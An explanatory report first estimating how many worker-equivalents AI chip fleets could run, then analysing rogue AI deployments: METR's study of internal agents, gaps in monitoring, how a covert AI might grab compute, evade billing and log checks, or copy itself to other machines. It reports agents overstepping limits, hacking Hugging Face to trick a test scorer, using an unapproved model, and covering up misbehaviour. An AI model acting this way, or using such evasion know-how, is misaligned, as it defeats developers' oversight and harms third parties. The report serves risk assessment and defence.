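The best public figures for tokens per second come from Epoch AI's throughput model of Kimi K2.6 running on 3.4 million recent Nvidia chips, or about 8.5 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI checked the throughput model against 111 test runs and cut its theoretical output by more than a third to match them. After that adjustment, each H100e produces about 2,350 output tokens a second when requests contain 8,000 input tokens, 700 with 25,000, and 59 with 128,000.

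For tokens per hour of human work, the low case below uses the top of the METR range, the middle case uses 300,000 (2.4 million in an eight-hour day), and the high case uses the speed of human thought. Companies' use of AI suggests the middle figure is reasonable. Epoch AI calculates that Meta's staff used about 1 million output tokens per person per day, and that Apple's allowance of up to $300 a day for some engineers would buy about 5 million from a leading model. Those tokens helped people who were also working, so they are only a loose guide to how many it would take to replace a person.

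| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per request | 128,000 | 25,000 | 8,000 |
| Output tokens per second per H100e | 59 | 700 | 2,350 |
| Tokens per hour of human work | 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 30,000 |
| Output of 1.743 million H100e per day | 8.9 trillion | 105 trillion | 354 trillion |
| Person-equivalents, 8-hour day | 1.1 million | 44 million | 1.5 billion |

The middle case gives a headcount of 44 million, and changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter most. Assuming short inputs raises the headcount to about 148 million, and assuming long ones lowers it to under 4 million. Using the speed of human thought raises it to about 440 million, and using the METR tasks that need the most tokens lowers it to 13 million. Varying the number of OpenAI's chips across Epoch AI's 90% range only moves it between 32 million and 56 million. Compute share depends on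 the number of chips, which is the best known of these quantities and the smallest source of error.

Aschenbrenner assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, a fifth of the rate in the table. Using his figure would raise the high case from 1.5 billion person-equivalents to more than 7 billion.

The extreme cases also describe different kinds of work. Short inputs and few tokens suit quick jobs such as answering a customer's letter. An agent that spends hours on a large program has to keep a lot of text in view and produces many tokens, so the low case is closer to the truth for difficult work. It may still be somewhat too low, because an agent's successive requests often begin with the same long text, and a server can reuse stored results instead of recomputing them. Artificial Analysis' *All articles* notes that most hardware benchmarks switch off this reuse, and describes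 a newer test that counts how many agents a system can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed.

The middle result fits reasonably well with Epoch AI's earlier estimate from October. OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 was about 3.6 times the 480,000 H100e in that estimate, which would raise its 7 million workers to about 25 million. Both estimates use the METR figures, so this is only a partial check.

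All these headcounts assume that the AI has the whole fleet to itself. OpenAI uses about half of the fleet to serve around a billion people and the other half for research. If the AI had only the half that serves users, the middle-case headcount would fall to 22 million. Taking that half would also mean no longer answering those users, who would notice within minutes.

The figures also go out of date quickly. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Li found that the world's capacity to run agents grew faster than its compute, so a typical H100e now supports more agents than it did a year ago. The same calculation for the end of 2026 would probably give several times as many workers.

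### Two large runs in 2026

The largest agent runs whose size developers have published are far smaller than these headcounts. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. That is up to 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years of full-time human work if an agent does as much in an hour as a person. At the middle case's exchange rate, an agent producing 35 tokens a second does only about 0.4 hours of human work in each hour, which lowers the total to about 185 years.

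OpenAI has not published how many chips the run used, but the serving figures allow a rough guess. If each agent ran at 35 tokens a second, 10,000 agents would need about 500 H100e at the middle case's output, or 12,500 at the rate imec measured for Kimi K3. Even the larger number is 0.7% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 and less than 0.1% of the world total. The real figure could be higher if OpenAI used a heavier model or ran each agent faster.

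The agents produced a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", giving infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the count of agents leaves out some of the most valuable labour in the project.

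Anthropic announced a smaller run the same month. About 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours, or about 20,000 agent-hours, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). This equals ten years of human work if an agent-hour is worth a human hour, and about four years at the middle exchange rate. By the same reasoning as before, the run would have needed between 50 and 1,200 H100e, at most about 0.1% of Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025.

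The agents found an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, which bacteria use to cut up the DNA of viruses and biologists use to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought people had probably guided the search more than the company suggested.

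The two runs show that thousands of agents can work for days on one project and produce something of value, but they are weak evidence about what millions could do. On the middle assumptions, OpenAI's whole fleet could supply 880,000 hours of human work in under four minutes. It probably couldn't produce a Millennium Prize proof every four minutes, though, because some steps of a proof depend on earlier ones and extra copies may repeat one another's work.

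### Why the same chips give different headcounts

Larger models need more arithmetic because a model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every weight it uses on a token. Epoch AI guessed in 2025 that GPT-5 used between 50 billion and 300 billion weights per token. A model at the top of that range needs six times as many operations per token as one at the bottom, so if arithmetic is the limit, the same chips can run only a sixth as many copies.

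Memory also sets a limit, which depends on how much text each copy has in view. A machine can read Kimi K2.6's weights, about 500 gigabytes, once to produce the next token for hundreds of sessions. But it must read each session's own stored results separately. Those results take up about 280 megabytes for about 8,500 tokens of text, and about 15 times as much for 128,000 tokens.

Smaller or more efficient models need less arithmetic and memory, so the same chips can run many more copies. Li and Bye, for example, estimated 1.9 billion copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro. That many agents could easily work more hours than all American knowledge workers do, but even that many small models might be unable to do the one task that mattered.

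A long-thinking model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers, so it uses more tokens per task. If it needs ten times as many, the same chips complete a tenth as many tasks, and the headcount falls to a tenth. But it may also solve problems that a faster model gets wrong, which would make the smaller workforce more useful.

The count also depends on how fast each copy runs. AI 2027 forecasts a million copies thinking at 50 times human speed, assuming that each produces 500 words a second. The same total output could come from 50 million copies producing 10 words a second each. For work that divides easily, such as checking a million documents, the two groups are equally useful. For a long chain of reasoning, the million fast copies are much better, because a fast copy can finish in a week what would take a slower one nearly a year.

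### The number of workers and their worth

A person-equivalent is a unit of output on tasks that the AI can already do. The METR exchange rate comes from software tasks, and the rate differs between jobs. GPT-5 can translate a document using far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking would take, so the same chips can do the work of more translators than programmers.

In November 2026, Epoch AI tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, although the first two lead its index of AI capabilities. OpenAI's chips might therefore run millions of copies of a model that together could not fully replace one Epoch AI employee. Because the copies share the same weights, they tend to share the same weaknesses, so running a million more may not supply a skill that one copy lacks.

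The headcount can also make a group of AIs look less valuable than it is. At the middle exchange rate, the Navier–Stokes run did about 185 years of human work. A company with 185 employees does that much work every year, but very few such companies could have solved the problem.

Even a small part of this workforce could matter a great deal if it worked on AI research. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers together have about 10,000 employees, not all of them researchers. In the middle case, OpenAI's fleet amounts to more than 4,000 person-equivalents for each of those employees. If the copies were good at AI research, 1% of the fleet would provide more than 40 person-equivalents per employee.

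## Running without permission inside an AI developer

The headcounts for OpenAI's fleet assumed an AI that already controlled every chip. In early 2026, the AI agents working inside four leading developers could plausibly have taken only about as much compute as one employee could use. That is perhaps 600 H100e, or 0.004% of the 16 million in operation at the end of 2025, and the developer would probably have found out within weeks.

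METR, the nonprofit whose software task timings went into those headcounts, uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The term covers an agent that starts a second agent on a machine nobody assigned to it and leaves it working there, but not a coding agent that botches a job an engineer gave it. Acharya and Delaney's *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* distinguishes an internal rogue deployment, in which an AI runs copies of itself on company servers, from self-exfiltration, in which it leaks itself out of the company. A copy that stays inside runs on the developer's chips and within the developer's reach, while one that leaves has to find chips elsewhere.

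### How METR examined four developers

The main evidence is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts). The companies also shared non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the models were improving.

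Studying internal models matters because developers use their most powerful systems for months before releasing them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that an internal system may also have different safeguards and permissions from the version customers get. Tests of released products can miss these differences.

METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR flagged a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant. A company could also leave silently any time before approving disclosures. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant,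 and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

These terms make the findings more reliable for the group than for any one company. A company with embarrassing results could have left without the public knowing, so the four that stayed may be better protected than the industry as a whole. METR stands by its conclusions.

### What the agents could take

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust.

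The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours writes in *Landmark new METR report* (2026), its account of the study, that an agent could take roughly as much compute as its human user could access, set up machines on it to run more agents, and hide this from casual oversight. Staff commonly let an agent act with its user's permissions, so it can often start any job the user can.

The other indication comes from David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile model. He found a gap in oversight that would have let an agent start a small, unmonitored operation with enough compute to run about one copy of an existing frontier model. Anthropic was fixing such problems as he found them.

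METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that agents could not hide a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or keep one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Agents did well where progress is easy to check, and finished some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. When Rein put together 16 effective and 16 ineffective plans for getting past Anthropic's monitoring, the company's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart.

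Rein did not think Anthropic's monitoring had a high chance of catching any one rogue action. But an AI would need many actions to achieve anything important, and he expected the company to catch it within days, or at most weeks. This is one person's estimate for one company. Rein also had an advantage over a real model, because nobody monitored his notes. METR thinks monitors who read them would have caught him almost immediately, and the models it studied had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks. His results may therefore be a better guide to what later models could do than to what the models of March 2026 could do.

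### Why an agent might take extra compute

METR found that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions, some of them egregious, to finish hard tasks or appear to have finished them. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios built to test how models behave when tempted.

In one case, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to use an older model, GPT-3.5, for a task, but the account for it had no credit left. The agent noted that the scoring checked only its output, searched online for a free AI model, and used that instead. Rob Wiblin, who presents the 80,000 Hours account, thinks such limits on compute were the main reason a model might start a rogue deployment in mid-2026. Developers usually cap the compute an agent can use on a task, and training has rewarded agents for getting tasks approved, which extra compute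 makes more likely.

An agent with this motive needs only a little compute for a short time. If it wants to finish a program before its credit runs out, a few more machines are enough, and it has no reason to keep them afterwards. An AI seeking lasting power would instead want as many chips as possible for as long as possible. Based on METR's evidence, a small, short-lived rogue deployment was therefore the most likely kind in March 2026.

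METR drew its incidents from public reports, private reports by the companies, and cheating in its own tests, so its evidence about motive covers only behavior that somebody noticed. An AI that sought power and hid it well would not appear in the collection. The agents were poor at hiding their actions, though, which makes it less likely that a serious attempt went unseen.

Later evidence also suggests that agents overreach on tasks. OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that the break-in was an offshoot of a larger effort to cheat on tests (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

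### One copy, one researcher, one fleet

METR's summary describes the limits in words, so converting them into chips takes some assumptions.

"One copy" of a frontier model here probably means one set of weights loaded onto enough chips to run it. Kimi K3 took about 20 H100e on imec's test machine. Epoch AI gives a few dozen chips as typical for a leading model, which would be around 100 H100e if the chips were recent. Since imec's machine ran 16 sessions at once, a gap big enough for one such copy might have let 16 agents work at once.

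No developer publishes how much compute one researcher can use, but it is possible to estimate a rough average. The five developers in Epoch AI's estimates used about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. If all of them put half into research, as OpenAI roughly did, and half of the leading developers' 10,000 or so employees run experiments, each of those 5,000 people would have about 600 H100e on average. The share of employees who run experiments is a guess. Dividing the research chips among all 10,000 employees would give 300 each. Someone in charge of a large experiment might have 6,000 or more.

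The table uses 20 H100e for one copy, 600 for a researcher and OpenAI's 1.74 million for a whole fleet. The person-equivalents come from the low and middle cases of the earlier OpenAI calculation.

| Holding | H100e | Share of 16 million | Sessions at imec's rate | Person-equivalents, low to middle case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of a frontier model | 20 | 0.0001% | 16 | 13 to 500 |
| One researcher's allocation | 600 | 0.004% | 480 | 380 to 15,000 |
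| OpenAI's whole fleet | 1,743,000 | 10.9% | 1.4 million | 1.1 million to 44 million |

The low case fits a covert operation better because it requires long sessions and careful reasoning. Even so, one overlooked machine could do the work of about a dozen people. A researcher's allocation is 30 times the size of one machine, and OpenAI's fleet is 2,900 times the size of that allocation.

### Moving up from one machine

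An agent can grow from one machine to a researcher's allocation only if it has its user's permissions and the user does not look closely. METR thought agents could plausibly do this at all four companies. The user might still notice experiments waiting longer for chips, as might any colleagues sharing the same machines.

The agent also needs model weights. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve access to weights, so an agent acting with one employee's permissions would still need a second person's approval. Google DeepMind was planning a similar rule in May 2026, and as far as 80,000 Hours knew, Meta had none. An agent that could not get its own weights might run a freely downloadable model instead, but each copy would probably do less useful work.

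Secretly taking over a whole fleet is far harder. An AI would need either the permissions of thousands of employees or the rights of the few administrators who decide what entire data centres run. Getting either would require a long series of steps without a serious mistake, and METR found agents weakest at this. The AI would also have to displace other work, since a developer's chips are busy with research and customers' requests. Well before it held the whole fleet, its deployment would reach the "significant scale" that agents could not hide from an investigation.

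A developer could also give a misaligned AI access to chips without realizing it. Stix and colleagues describe a company that unknowingly uses a scheming AI, one that covertly pursues misaligned goals, to automate AI research. The AI could gain access to more and more resources through its job. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now leads the AI Futures Project, told senators that the group that attacked Hugging Face had about a thousand agents, and that companies that automate their research will have groups hundreds of times larger (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo 2026). Humans would then resemble a board of directors, relying on explanations written by AIs.

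If "hundreds of times" means 300, such a company would run 300,000 agents. At imec's rate, they would need 375,000 H100e, which is 2.3% of the common total and about a fifth of OpenAI's fleet. At the middle case's output, with each agent producing 35 tokens a second, they would need only 15,000 H100e, or 0.1% of the total.

Those agents would not count as a rogue deployment under METR's definition, because the company would know about them and have approved their use of the chips. But it might not know what goals they were pursuing. An AI in that position would still have to hide what it was doing with the chips, but would no longer have to hide that it was using them. Kokotajlo gives about a 50% chance that companies will have automated AI research by the end of 2028.

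### Why a developer's own data centre is the largest prize

Wiblin compares a misaligned AI to the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly said he robbed banks because that was where the money was. An AI would attack an AI company because the compute is there.

To run copies of itself outside its developer, an AI must first get its weights out of the company, which for a model like Kimi K3 means moving 1.4 terabytes of data. It must then find machines with enough fast memory to hold the weights, and software that runs the model efficiently. The developer's data centre already has the weights loaded on suitable machines, and engineers have spent months tuning the software. An AI should therefore be able to run more copies per chip inside the company than on a collection of machines found elsewhere.

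The copies should also be more capable. Acharya and Delaney note that internal systems may be well ahead of anything the public can use, especially in AI research, cybersecurity and biotechnology. An AI that took over a developer's chips might run the strongest model in the world, while an AI limited to downloadable weights would run a model that its opponents could also run.

Large groups of agents are also common inside a developer. OpenAI put about 10,000 to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, and 16 extra sessions would be hard to notice among that many. By contrast, even one machine full of AI chips would be hard to explain at a small accounting firm.

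Few other targets offer as many chips under one organisation, since each of the four developers' fleets held at least 6% of world compute.

### Why the hold would be short

The company that pays for those chips also keeps records of them and can take them away. Whether the records would reveal a rogue deployment depends partly on its size. OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025, divided by the average size of its fleet that year, comes to about $1.75 for each H100e for an hour. At that price, the three holdings in the table would cost:

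- about $840 a day for one machine
- about $25,000 a day for a researcher's allocation
- about $73 million a day for the whole fleet

OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or $137 million a day. Its accountants could easily miss $840, or attribute it to a forgotten experiment. An unexplained $25,000 a day would add up to $175,000 in a week, and a manager checking one researcher's budget might well ask about it.

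Besides the bills, cloud services log who started each job and when, and other systems record network traffic and the commands that agents run. According to 80,000 Hours, an AI under investigation would need all of these records to be consistent, and a single discrepancy could expose it. This protection works only if agents cannot alter the records. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should treat their logging and monitoring tools as security-critical, because AIs were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

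Once a developer has found a rogue deployment, it can stop the jobs, cancel the permissions they used, or cut the power. When the developer rents its chips, the cloud company could do the same, even if the AI had locked out the developer's staff.

A company might know that something was running without permission but be unable to find it. A 20-H100e machine is about 1/60,000 of the fleet Anthropic used at the end of 2025. Anthropic could stop everything and restart only the jobs its staff could vouch for. At $1.75 per H100e-hour, the idle chips would cost about $2 million an hour. The lost sales and interrupted research would cost more, but a company that took the threat seriously could afford the shutdown.

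Both of METR's limits depend on the company taking the threat seriously, since they refer to an "active investigation" and a "high-priority" shutdown. If nobody investigates, even a clumsy deployment can survive. Managers in a close race with a rival might wait for firmer proof before stopping their best model. Companies mostly use their own models to monitor their agents, so the monitor may share the faults of the model it is watching. They can test for this by checking whether the monitor flags staged examples of misconduct, but 80,000 Hours found that companies were not yet doing so at scale.

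### How size trades against security

An AI that takes more chips can do more work each hour but is likely to lose them sooner. One machine held for two weeks supplies 6,720 chip-hours. A researcher's allocation supplies the same amount in about 11 hours, and OpenAI's whole fleet does so in 14 seconds. An AI that took 30 times as many chips would get less total computation only if the company stopped it more than 30 times sooner.

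This measure overstates what an AI could do with brief control of the fleet. Five minutes of the fleet supplies about 145,000 chip-hours, which one machine would need ten months to match, but an AI could do little in five minutes. A program may need to run for an hour before anyone can tell whether it works, and a person may take a day to answer an email. For work like that, one machine that nobody notices for two weeks is more useful than a million chips that the company shuts off within a few hours.

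If a grab failed, the AI would also lose future opportunities. The company would investigate, fix the security gap, and probably withdraw or retrain the model. Taking a single machine is less likely to provoke this response. 80,000 Hours says an AI that briefly controlled compute without being noticed might, for example, plant weaknesses in the company's software to make later sabotage easier. It expects the company to find and reverse most of this after catching the AI.

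An AI might try to hold a large amount of compute securely by spreading it across many small holdings, so that losing one would leave the others. Three thousand machines across a developer's systems would come to 60,000 H100e, or 0.4% of world compute. But the AI would have to find a separate opportunity to take each machine, and its copies would have to coordinate without leaving suspicious traces. If discovering one machine led the company to search for the rest, the holdings would not be independent, and each added machine would make the whole group less safe.

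In March 2026, therefore, agents could plausibly have held a small amount of compute with some security, but METR's limits ruled out holding a large amount for long. Kokotajlo's automated companies would remove much of this trade-off between size and security, because their agents would hold large numbers of chips with the owner's consent. The owner could still switch the agents off, but it would need a reason to, and it would get most of its information from them.

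### What has changed since the pilot

METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the study in late 2026. No second Frontier Risk Report had appeared by early December. METR has since published narrower studies of single companies.

In October, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. A METR employee carried out the test with an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found several new vulnerabilities, so the weaknesses Rein had found were not unique to Anthropic.

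Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is more reassuring. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that if a model's misalignment is known, the company is likely to mitigate any catastrophic harm from internal use. Anthropic considers mitigation only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment is both unknown and pervasive, but it thinks severe misalignment of that kind is very unlikely. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thinks those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

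Evaluators now have better access, at least at Anthropic. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The same announcement lists compute among the subjects too commercially sensitive to share in full. METR may therefore learn how many chips an agent could reach but not be free to publish the number. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

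The agents have become more capable too. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the length of the tasks AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person, is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it has grown about fivefold since the pilot ended in mid-March. Most of the tasks involve software and have answers that are easy to check, so the trend is weak evidence about stealth and strategic judgement, the skills that agents lacked in March.

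If those skills have improved, rogue deployments would probably start lasting longer before they started getting much bigger. A deployment's initial size depends mainly on the permissions that staff give their agents, while how long it survives depends on how well the agents avoid mistakes. If a deployment on one machine went unnoticed for twice as long, it would use twice as many chip-hours, but its share of world compute would still be 0.0001%.

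## Taking computers and accounts that belong to others

An AI could also gain compute by taking over computers or accounts outside its developer. Three well-documented episodes from 2026 suggest that this yields very little. In July, OpenAI's agents reached dozens of servers at another company but probably gained almost no AI compute. In March, human attackers stole access to AI models worth at most about 480 H100e for three weeks, or 0.003% of the 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025. In an experiment published in May, a model copied itself from one machine to the next, but the four machines together amounted to only about 2 H100e.

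### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that ran the agent's commands. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

METR and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated what followed. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

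Agents got onto the internet on 8 July. OpenAI's technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face to 11–13 July. In those two days, agents ran their own commands on 41 servers, gained full administrator rights on at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from initial access to one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets, but the company found no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts.

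The agents also used four accounts at four other services, according to OpenAI (2026). They used one to relay traffic and prepare files, and another to store data. They only read from the other two.

None of this gave the agents much compute. The 41 servers handled datasets, which ordinary processors can do, so they probably had few or no AI chips. Even if all 41 had been eight-chip machines like the one imec used to run Kimi K3, they would have provided 820 H100e, or 0.005% of the world total. The agents came closer to a supply of AI chips at Modal, a cloud company that rents them out. They took over a customer's application there and used it as a relay, but Modal confirmed that they had not compromised its own platform.

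Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, 11 days after the agents first got online, and OpenAI connected the alarm to the attack the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that the company missed or failed to act on. In late June, for example, OpenAI's staff traced a security alert to these tests and advised that there was no need to stop them.

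### Where the agents did their thinking

The models' own inference almost certainly stayed on OpenAI's servers, though the public evidence is indirect. Many of the agents' test runs ended early on 12 July, including those of every central coordinator that METR had identified. Activity against Hugging Face then dropped sharply, whereas copies running on outside machines could have carried on.

METR also randomly sampled 100 messages from the agents' main message board and tried to trace each to a transcript OpenAI had recorded. It concluded that the agents in those transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. An independent copy taking part in the discussion would probably have left messages that matched no transcript.

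The evidence is weaker for the following week, because METR's investigation covered events only up to 13 July and did not examine the extent of the security compromise. On 19 July, agents gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's research clusters. The commentary *…but have the weights left the server?* calls on OpenAI to show that no copy of the model is running elsewhere, though it accepts that such a copy is not very likely. The request is reasonable, because a copy that stayed quiet would not have appeared on the message board.

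The agents could reach so many machines without outside compute because an agent can run on one machine and act on another. The model runs on the developer's chips and writes a command, which a relay passes to a distant server. The server carries out the command and returns the result, which the model reads before writing its next command. Only the machine that runs the model needs AI chips. Most commands are short text, so one agent can direct dozens of servers, much as a human administrator can manage a thousand from a laptop.

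OpenAI was already supplying all the compute the agents needed. If 700 agents each produced 35 tokens a second, they would need about 35 H100e at the output assumed in the middle case for OpenAI's fleet, or 875 H100e at the rate imec measured for Kimi K3. Even the larger figure is about 0.005% of the world total. OpenAI had provided those chips for separate tests, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the agents could pool work and computing power across the tests by communicating. The main compute they misused was therefore OpenAI's own.

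The agents were also looking for information rather than chips. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. More chips would not have helped with a task that had no solution. An AI with a different goal might have used the same access to look for machines that could run its weights.

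OpenAI could end the agents' thinking because it happened in one place, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and inference of the internal model. Any programs the agents had left on outside servers could still have run their existing instructions, but they could not have adapted when those instructions failed. To keep thinking, an agent would have needed a copy of the weights on other chips or a way to use a developer's model from outside.

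### A stolen key worth $600,000

An API key is a code, like a password, that lets a customer's programs use a developer's models over the internet. In March 2026, attackers stole one from METR. According to METR (2026), they used it over three weeks to run publicly available models, and the usage would have cost about $600,000. METR did not have to pay because the developer had given it free credits.

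METR did not notice for several reasons. Its own evaluations use huge numbers of tokens, and its staff were used to seeing error messages about usage limits, many of them spurious. Its internal dashboard did not show everyone when requests were hitting those limits. Because the credits were free, no bill would arrive and no budget would run out, and METR could not at the time set a spending limit on that kind of key.

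METR's legitimate use could be heavier than the theft. While investigating the Hugging Face attack that summer, METR used about $400,000 of credits in six days, or about $67,000 a day, whereas the thieves had averaged about $29,000 a day.

The value of the stolen usage can be converted into chips:

**average H100e = dollars ÷ (price per chip-hour × hours)**

At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, $600,000 pays for about 480 H100e running continuously for three weeks (504 hours), or 0.003% of the world total. That is a little less than the 600 H100e estimated earlier for one researcher inside a developer. The assumed price is at the low end of the market. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives a cloud price of $5 to $8 an hour for two H100s, or $2.50 to $4 each.

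The result is an upper estimate because the $600,000 is based on what a developer charges for its models, and that price covers staff, research, idle capacity and profit as well as chips. If half of the price went on chips, the thieves used about 240 H100e. A developer that pays less than $2.50 an hour per chip, as OpenAI appears to, can supply more chip-hours per dollar, but that probably does not cancel out the markup.

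Counting tokens gives a much lower estimate. At the price implied by Apple's allowance for its engineers, about $60 per million output tokens, $600,000 buys 10 billion tokens. Spread over three weeks, that is about 5,500 tokens a second. At Kimi K2.6's throughput, this would take about 8 H100e with medium-length inputs and 93 with long ones. A heavier model would need more, but the true number could easily be below 100.

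Even so, at the middle exchange rate of 300,000 tokens per hour of human work, 10 billion tokens are worth about 33,000 hours, or 200 people working eight-hour days for the whole three weeks. At a million tokens per hour, they are worth 60 people.

The holder of a stolen key chooses what the model works on, but the developer keeps the weights and can cancel the key at any moment. An AI with METR's key could have run many copies of a public model, but it could have run copies of itself only if it was one of the models the key covered. OpenAI's internal research model, for example, could not have continued its work this way.

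Thieves are more likely to be noticed when the victim is small. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) describes a development company in Mexico that normally spent about $180 a month on AI. In February, someone ran up about $82,000 on its Google key in roughly two days. By the same conversion, that is nearly 700 H100e, more than the METR thieves used on average at any one time, but it was also about 455 times the company's usual monthly bill. An intruder who wants to keep using a stolen key for long needs one from a customer whose normal use is large and irregular.

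Few such customers exist, so it would be hard for an AI to gain a large amount of compute through stolen keys. To use 1% of the end-2025 stock, or 160,000 H100e, an AI would need more than 330 thefts the size of METR's running at once. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the usage would cost $400,000 an hour. Even if none of the customers noticed, the developer could see the total on its own servers. METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where it can and now monitors them for unusual use.

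### Copying a model onto another machine

A model that runs on a stolen machine does not depend on anyone's API. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether current models could set up a copy on such a machine by themselves. In a single prompt, they told an agent to break into a particular target and install a complete working model there, including the weights, the software that runs them, and the program that lets the model act as an agent. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

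The targets were web applications that the researchers had built, each with one simple weakness. Four Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, tried to copy themselves. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have no access to their own weights, so they tried to install a Qwen model instead. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | What it tried to copy | Runs | Working copies |
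|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | itself | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | itself | 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | itself | 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 48 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 85 | 0% |
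| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 33% |

Some models often refused the task. The largest Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 runs, so it made a working copy in only 7% of all its runs. GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs. These refusals offer little protection. The researchers could often avoid them by describing the task differently, and anyone with a model's weights can train its refusals away.

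Installing the model was usually harder than breaking in. Claude Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target in every run it did not refuse, but it got a copy working in only 16% of them. The largest Qwen model gained full control in 64% of runs and got a copy working in 19%. Control of a machine therefore does not reliably predict whether an AI can run on it. The gap may close quickly, though, because Opus 4.6, released three months after Opus 4.5, succeeded five times as often.

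The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. In one test, they gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy copied itself to one in Finland, and the copy in Finland copied itself to one in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened. Three of the machines had a single A100, an older Nvidia chip that counts as about a third of an H100e, and the last had one H100. Together, the four machines had about 2 H100e, or one eight-millionth of the world total.

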